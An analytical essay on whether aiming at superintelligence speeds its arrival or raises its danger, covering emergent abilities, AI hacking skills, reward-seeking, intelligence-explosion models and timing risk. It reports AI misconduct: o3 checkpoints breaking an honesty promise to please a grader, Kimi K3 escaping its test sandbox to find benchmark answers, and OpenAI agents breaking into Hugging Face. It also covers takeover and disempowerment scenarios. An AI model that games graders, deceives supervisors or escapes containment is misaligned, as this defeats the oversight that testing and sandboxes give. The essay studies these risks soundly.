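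A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Its launch post on Kimi, the company's product site, describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once, all in one model. In one test described in the post, the model built a simulator of human walking and improved it over 167 missions, diagnosing problems along the way, until the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds without falling. Moonshot presents this kind of independence as a selling point.

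Drexler could reply that a general model still provides a service when it works on a limited task for a limited time. Sotala's definition includes some agents trained by reinforcement learning, as long as they work in separate episodes. But the limits then come from whoever sets the task rather than from the system's design, and they loosen as customers hand over longer projects.

Drexler and these critics disagree about what the result would look like, but both give reasons to expect very broad and powerful AI even if no one aims at superintelligence. Neither shows that commercial demand would be enough to produce superintelligence. A company that wants help with invoices may not pay extra for a model that is better at physics than any living person. Drug companies, chip designers and AI developers might, because better research is worth a great deal to them. Progress would therefore probably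 continue after most customers were satisfied.

### Whether developers would see it coming

A company that didn't want to build superintelligence might still notice that it was getting close. How much warning it got would depend partly on whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters got almost no simple arithmetic problems right, while the larger versions did much better.

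Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if all L tokens are right. The score is then roughly p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this is about 0.1% when p is 50%, 35% when p is 90% and 90% when p is 99%. So as the model gets steadily better at choosing tokens, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of the results with partial credit, the jumps disappeared.

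In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found another cause of sudden jumps in ability. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, copies of the same size either learned the skill or failed almost completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. Companies have the same problem with their largest models, which are too expensive to train dozens of times.

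These explanations make the jumps less mysterious, but they don't give developers much more warning, because a developer would have to measure the right skill in small enough steps to notice the gradual improvement. In practice, the all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters. If a cyberattack takes ten steps, a small improvement can take a model from completing nine of them to carrying out the whole attack.

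### Hacking skills as a by-product

The best recent evidence of abilities that developers didn't explicitly train for comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which they attributed to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

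Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten separate targets. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a system and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

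Outside testers also found a clear improvement. Epoch AI, an American research group, collected scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called it a step up from earlier models, but said performance in this area had already been improving quickly. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. p^L may explain part of the contrast, because an exploit usually takes several steps and fails if any one of them fails. An observer in 2025 could reasonably have expected AI to become good at hacking soon without knowing which model would be the first to do so.

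The claim that Mythos Preview was "not explicitly trained" to exploit software flaws is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic did train the model to write and repair code, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that help a model fix a flaw also help it exploit one. Their claim also covers only Mythos Preview, not later Mythos models. Still, Mythos Preview is a good example of how work on a useful ability can produce a dangerous one.

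Moonshot has gone further and tested what happens when a developer tries to leave the dangerous ability out. The company noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software as training continued. It traced this to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company removed both before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, while retaining general coding skills. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it could make the program run code of its choosing within three attempts.

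Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still kept about five-sixths of the other version's improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points).

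The comparison shows that general training made the model much better at hacking even after Moonshot had tried to prevent this. It doesn't show that a model can learn to hack without ever reading about hacking. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot's filters may also have missed some relevant material. The company had included security tasks in its training before it took them out, so the unrestricted version's hacking ability was partly intended.

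Superintelligence would be a big step up from hacking. But research skill is at least as closely related to general reasoning and coding as hacking is, so a company that improved its models' reasoning and coding for commercial reasons would find it hard to avoid improving their research skill too.

### How unwanted aims can arise

A superintelligence that appeared as a side effect would be less worrying if it reliably did what its developers wanted, but recent experiments suggest that training for ability alone can also change what a model pursues. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's attempts. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

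Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure how much a model seeks reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on separate sets of invented documents. The two sets made opposite claims about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. The more the copies' behavior diverged, each toward what its documents said the grader rewards, the more the model was seeking reward.

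In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points with more training. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

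These versions of o3 were unfinished, and safety training might have improved their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would always solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks in safety training too. They also worry about what such a model would do when it isn't being graded, or when it is powerful enough to interfere with the grading. Reward-seeking doesn't have to lead to a bid for power, but it would make good behaviour during tests much less informative.

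*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) describes mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model makes 100,000 attempts at tasks in a single environment. Training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 100,000 times, and it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards just as often. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, but the general habit can still be reinforced up to 100,000 times.

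This matters to whether superintelligence could arrive as a side effect because companies use varied training to make general products. Training on hundreds of domains gives Moonshot a commercial advantage, and on this theory it also creates good conditions for reward-seeking. Kimi K3 had already shown something like reward-seeking in August, when, as Constantin recounts, it escaped from the restricted environment where testers were running it and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A month earlier, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) connects that incident with researchers' fears that safety measures are falling behind.

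### Whether a side effect would be less dangerous

Developers who don't expect superintelligence would probably prepare for it badly. Anthropic discovered how good Mythos Preview was at hacking because it regularly tests its models for that skill. It then gave a limited group of partners access to the model so they could start securing important software. A company that thought it was improving a sales assistant might not have tested for hacking at all, and might have given the system access to customers' accounts and left it running overnight.

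On the other hand, a later arrival leaves more time for safety research. In the previous section's invented example, deliberate pursuit brought superintelligence forward by three years. On those rough figures, the overall risk would be just as high without deliberate pursuit if poor preparation raised the chance of catastrophe after a too-early arrival from 30% to about 36%. So a fairly modest loss of care could cancel the benefit of three extra years. But a frontier developer would find it harder to remain so unprepared as AI became more capable.

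Some people hope the market would provide the care. In the 2015 discussion on LessWrong, the commenter TheAncientGeek suggested that an AGI descended from something like Siri would probably be friendly, because customers choose friendly products. Another commenter, gjm, answered that "the marketplace selects friendly-looking agents." Companies have sold cars with known dangerous defects and mortgages that people couldn't repay, and these products seemed friendly enough at the time of sale. TheAncientGeek replied that people had made those decisions, not the products, and that buyers want agents that are on their side. The o3 results favour gjm's view. Customers, like graders, judge a model by what they can see of its work, and a model can learn to please them without sharing their aims.

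MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, thinks the builder's intentions would make no difference to the risk. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. A company could do that while trying to develop a superintelligence, a chatbot or a cure for cancer. If MIRI is right, superintelligence that arrives as a side effect is safer only if it arrives late enough for the methods to have changed.

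Accepting the point about intentions doesn't require being as confident as MIRI about extinction. But intentions can still affect which system gets built. Someone who wants a superintelligence has a reason to make it as general and independent as possible and to use it for AI research. A company selling translation has less reason to do any of this, and the result might be safer if it sold only bounded services of the kind Drexler describes. However, many companies now sell general agents because customers want them.

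Other researchers expect plenty of warning. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres all ran automatically. Robotics develops much more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene, as would autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

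This is a serious argument against a sudden extinction, and it applies whether or not anyone was aiming at superintelligence. It also suggests one advantage of ordinary commerce, which is that customers and regulators can examine products on sale. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, worked for two years without releasing any. But a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there. Each step in automating a port or a chip factory would save money, and a system that still depended on people could cooperate until it no longer needed them. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that, in a fully automated economy, a superintelligence might decide that humans were a drain on resources.

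MIRI also expects the time between human-level AI and superintelligence to be short. Its example is Go, where within a year computers went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It adds that AI will probably have a mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills before it reaches superintelligence, so there may be no obvious moment to warn people. Go is a favourable case for this view because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Running a mine or testing a drug takes much longer, and the results are harder to judge. Hacking is closer to Go because an exploit either works or doesn't, and AI has already passed the checkpoints in hacking quickly.

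Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument for gradual change further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people had to redesign factories, laws and habits around them. Where mistakes could do serious harm, they expect the use of AI to lag far behind what it can do in a laboratory. People would need to see a system work well on less important tasks before they trusted it with a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their access and monitoring them, and they would rather make society more resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading.

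On this view, it matters little whether a laboratory was aiming at superintelligence, because the danger comes from adoption, which happens slowly and outside the laboratory. Rapid improvement in models doesn't refute that. The view is less convincing where a system can do harm without anybody adopting it. A hospital may take ten years to let AI choose treatments, but a criminal can download a model's weights and attack the hospital the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use the same tools, which is also Anthropic's long-term hope for Mythos Preview. Their argument is also weaker inside AI companies, which can adopt a new model for their own research almost immediately.

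In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future through the slow adoption of AI, without a sudden takeover or any single system that seeks power. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence even when their leaders don't care about them. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, they lose that influence. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments with oil wealth can neglect theirs. The companies could then use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which would make the change hard to reverse.

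The story resembles Critch and Russell's production web, but it doesn't depend on automated companies using up the oxygen, and it can happen without superintelligence. Checkpoints also look less dependable in this story, because the people in charge of them may gain from letting the process continue. Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how hard voters would fight to keep their influence while they still had it, and some governments might tax automated companies heavily and share out the money. But if a lasting loss of control can happen this way, persuading companies to give up superintelligence as a goal would do little to prevent it if they kept selling replacements for human work.

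## Whether aiming at superintelligence brings it sooner

Aiming at superintelligence brings it closer only if the goal changes how much money goes into AI, who works on it, which ideas researchers try, or how much of the research they give to AI systems.

### Money, people and the choice of research

Superintelligence offers investors an unusually large potential payoff. As a hypothetical example, a 2% chance of a business worth $10 trillion is worth $200 billion, before any discount for delay or risk. That could justify more spending than any forecast of chatbot subscriptions would. Safe Superintelligence had no sales, so it presumably raised its $7 billion on similar reasoning.

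OpenAI is a bigger and less clear case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on serving customers. Revenue that year was roughly $3.7 billion, so investors paid for much of the research. But investors also cover losses at companies with no interest in superintelligence. Amazon, for example, didn't make an annual profit until 2003. Some of OpenAI's backers may have wanted only a share of the future market for office software.

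The effect on the AI workforce is harder to judge. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta does not add to the world's supply of AI researchers. The goal of superintelligence speeds up AI research only if it attracts people who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance, or moves researchers to places where they have more computing power and get more done.

A developer that wants superintelligence also has a reason to prefer general methods over features customers ask for. But aiming directly at a goal can make it harder to reach. In a 2011 experiment, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends that came close to the exit. When they rewarded programs for getting closer to the exit, they found a solution in 3 of 40 runs. When they rewarded programs only for ending up somewhere new, they found one in 39 of 40. They later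 argued that the same is true of ambitious goals in science, because the steps that lead to such a goal often don't resemble it.

In AI, too, aiming at a goal has not always brought it sooner. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ten years from 1982 building computers that were supposed to reason by formal logic, but ordinary workstations overtook them. OpenAI, which aimed at AGI from the start, spent years on a robot hand and a system that played the video game Dota 2 before language models became its main business. Meanwhile, video gamers were paying for the development of the chips that made modern AI possible.

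A large company can fund several approaches, and its customers soon complain if its models are bad. A small dedicated group with one theory and no customers is more likely to work in the wrong direction. If its theory is right, the group might save years, but otherwise its money and researchers might have contributed more elsewhere.

### The feedback loop in automated AI research

Aiming at superintelligence could probably matter most in automating AI research. Any software company will use AI to write code, but one that wants superintelligence also has a reason to automate all the work of designing the next model. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to IFP, an American policy think tank, Anthropic's leaders have also given 2028 as an estimate for full automation.

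The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual model of what would happen next, which comes from the economics of growth. Let E be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research work they do per unit of computing. It grows at the rate

dE/dt = δ × L^λ × E^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. It is at most 1, since twice as many researchers working at once usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent β allows for diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

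With human researchers, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, L equals C × E, where C is the computing power that the developer assigns to research. The equation becomes

dE/dt = δ × C^λ × E^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by E gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × E^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is greater, each doubling takes longer unless the developer keeps adding computing power. The table shows how much this matters when computing power is fixed and the first doubling takes six months.

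| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 21 months | 10 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. In this model, the same computers then provide about a thousand times as much research labour, but the AI is no more intelligent than at the start. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound because developers could also use the labour to make AI more intelligent.

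A developer can control one of the inputs to this equation, the computing power it gives to research. If λ is 0.6, doubling that computing power makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The developer could do this immediately by serving fewer customers, which a company that only wanted sales would be reluctant to do.

### Whether the loop would lead to an explosion

Sceptics doubt that λ is greater than β. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since speeding up most parts of a process doesn't help much if one essential part stays slow.

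Chip research did have diminishing returns, but they would not have been strong enough to stop a feedback loop. While the research effort grew 18-fold, or about 7% a year, chip density grew about 35% a year and ended up more than a million times higher. Steady growth of that kind implies that λ was about five times β (35 divided by 7). If each gain in density had brought an equal gain in research labour, there would have been far more labour than the next doubling required.

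AI software might have worse returns than chips, and the data on it are poorer. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the data in 2025 for Forethought, a British research group, and concluded that software progress could plausibly accelerate without any extra computers. In a related model from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend heavily on guesses about λ and β, so they are best read as a summary of the modellers' uncertainty.

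Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in skills such as chess. Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. The usual rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in strength. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence, so a linear trend is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

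Ord's own objection to the more extreme forecasts is that they ignore the time it takes to develop each model. When λ is greater than β, the equation predicts infinite efficiency by a definite date, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a few years. But a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that efficiency can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the improvement in each cycle.

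Some cycles are short, such as rewriting the software around a model, but those improvements would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks growth will most likely speed up as machines take over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This isn't very reassuring, since AI could pass human researchers by a wide margin long before growth levels off.

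AI researchers as a group have been undecided for years about whether automating research would greatly speed up progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them how likely it was to be broadly correct that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was 41–60%, the same as in earlier rounds since 2016.

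### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it was growing about tenfold a year instead of sevenfold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

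These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tested judgment in the same update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment about which experiment to run next is a large part of AI research, and developers can't easily train it with reinforcement learning because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

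*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's internal horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about a year and a half to grow 33-fold and reach the forecast level. Naam's more serious point is that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. That is a short period, but real work inside AI companies is the kind of work that would have to speed up for the feedback loop to operate.

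Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, prefer to look at pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan) and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki) give their companies' records of pretraining loss, the average −log p penalty on text the model hasn't seen. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity.

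OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

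Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027. But the jump in early 2026 may have a more ordinary explanation. A LessWrong commenter points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power could have arrived together. The sample of code was also small, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but gw's explanation is simple and fits the dates well.

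Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that when loss is held constant, the capability of downloadable reasoning models still rises about half as fast as it does for the best downloadable reasoning models overall.

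Putting different models on one scale is difficult because the tests keep changing. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, using models with scores on more than one test. They found that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

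Kaplan also thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have usually been too high. This makes research more important than the size of training runs, and a feedback loop would need that to be the case. Computing still matters because researchers use it to test ideas, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

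Better data may matter more than either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times a year, well below Ho's figure of six. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and used tiny training runs, and some methods work better at larger scale. AI could help collect and filter data, but some good data comes from paying experts to produce it, which requires money more than automated researchers.

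### Has AI already sped up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data and staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

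They have some reason for caution. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, although those tests cover only models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in training. This suggests that the earlier acceleration came from a new method, large-scale reinforcement learning, and may not have required AI to do any of the research.

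Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that this implies coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, even instant coding could only double the amount of research they finish. Some of the additional code may also be for ideas that weren't worth trying when code took longer to write.

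Computing power is another possible cause of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this model, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its pace with the same computers, but only twice as much if it had also doubled its computing for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half when the extra computing is counted, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

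The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of computers would slow an intelligence explosion. Ten times as much labour with the same computers would make progress 3.5 times as fast. Some economists think extra labour would add almost nothing, because every idea would still have to be tested on the same limited supply of computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strictest versions of this view, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

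Some new methods also work only in very large training runs, so researchers without more computers might never discover them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion but expects the effect to be small. METR's findings made Davidson considerably more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

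### How much would have happened anyway?

None of these measurements shows why people did the work, and a more reliable coding agent helps both customers and the company's own researchers.

Commercial demand for such agents is very large. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 with available figures. Anthropic, which mostly avoids the word "superintelligence", grew about tenfold a year, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. This revenue pays for more computing power, which improves the products, so a company interested only in profit would have strong reason to continue.

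Commercial demand could therefore explain most of the automation so far, since customers pay for AI that can write code, fix it and run experiments. It explains less well why a developer would train AI to judge which AI research is worth doing. Drug and chip companies would pay for research judgment in their own fields, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies needs to know how to train a frontier model. If a developer spent heavily on teaching its agents to choose AI experiments, that would suggest the goal of building superintelligence was having an effect.

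Deliberately pursuing superintelligence saves less time when commercial progress is already fast. If superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace of research, and deliberate pursuit makes research 18% faster, it arrives about a year and a half sooner. But if AI built for commercial reasons has already made research 1.7 times as fast, superintelligence is only 5.9 years away without deliberate pursuit, and the same 18% speedup saves less than 11 months. If commercial research alone would take ten years, deliberate pursuit would have to make research 43% faster to save the three years in the earlier example of A and S, which is a lot for companies that already spend most of their money on AI.

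### What the comparison with China can show

China's national policy puts more emphasis on using AI than on building superintelligence, which makes the country look at first like a natural experiment. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. They set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. American policy has also promoted wider use, but American companies talk far more about superintelligence.

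The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, which suggests that a country can get close to the frontier without making superintelligence a national goal. But Chinese companies may not share their government's priorities. Alibaba says it is aiming for superintelligence, and DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI. People also disagree about whether the government itself is racing.

Intent can't explain the size of the gap either. American export controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips, which would hold back its companies however much they wanted superintelligence. On the other hand, they can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. IFP also wants the American government to counter "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Companies that can easily keep up with a leader may still be unable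 to take its place. If no American company had aimed at AGI, Chinese companies might have had much less to copy.

Records of how companies use their computing power would be better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. If several companies did this for years, outsiders could see whether those that adopted the goal of building superintelligence shifted more computing power from serving customers to research than similar companies that did not.

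Aiming at superintelligence probably sped up progress most before AI products had a large market. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 when language models had few paying customers, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Someone else would probably have built a large language model, since Google already had the transformer and plenty of computing power, but perhaps some years later. Now that customers fund so much of the work, one company giving up the goal would delay superintelligence very little. The goal could become important again if AI gets good enough to run the research itself, because a company would then have to choose between selling access to its best models and reserving them to build the next one.

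## Whether an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety

If deliberate pursuit brings superintelligence three years earlier, people have three fewer years to make it safe. They also spend less time exposed to engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might help to prevent. An earlier arrival is more dangerous overall only if the lost safety work adds more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

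### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk grows the longer a dangerous condition lasts. The longer countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, for example, the more chances there are for a war to start by mistake. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it doesn't depend much on how long the move takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, which is no safer at twice the speed.

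Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, meaning a danger faced once, so waiting helps only if people use the time to make the step safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the step risk is 20% today, that five years of safety work would halve it, and that other dangers add a state risk of 1% a year, which a safe superintelligence would end. After a five-year delay, the chance of avoiding both is 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or about 86%, so the delay lowers the total risk from 20% to about 14%. If the state risk is 3% a year, that chance is 0.97⁵ × 0.90, or about 77%, and the delay raises the total risk to about 23%. Building now and waiting five years are equally dangerous when the state risk is about 2.3% a year.

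In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the state risk accumulates. If the step risk falls at a constant proportional rate r and the state risk is h a year, the best time to launch is when the step risk reaches h/(h + r). If the step risk halves every five years, r is about 0.139. With a state risk of 1% a year, the best time to launch is then after about eight years, when the step risk has fallen to 7%. With a state risk of 3% a year, the best time is within the first year, when the step risk is about 18%.

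Realistic state risks are probably much lower than either figure, because only extinction or a lasting loss of human control counts as a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. That leaves less than 0.1% a year for all other causes. At 0.1%, the five-year delay would cut the total risk from 20% to about 10%. Ord's figures are informed guesses, but the state risk would have to be more than 20 times higher for the delay to increase the total risk. McAleese (2022) similarly concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined.

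AI can also raise the state risk before superintelligence arrives. Models that can break into computers or help someone design a pathogen are dangerous for as long as people have access to them, so *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) counts the operation of existing models as a state risk. Waiting just short of superintelligence could therefore be more dangerous than waiting with AI at its 2020 level. But this is a reason to hurry only if superintelligence would remove those dangers.

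### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that banning a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people could still influence which technologies came first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, governments could fund vaccines and disease sensors while trying to delay biological weapons.

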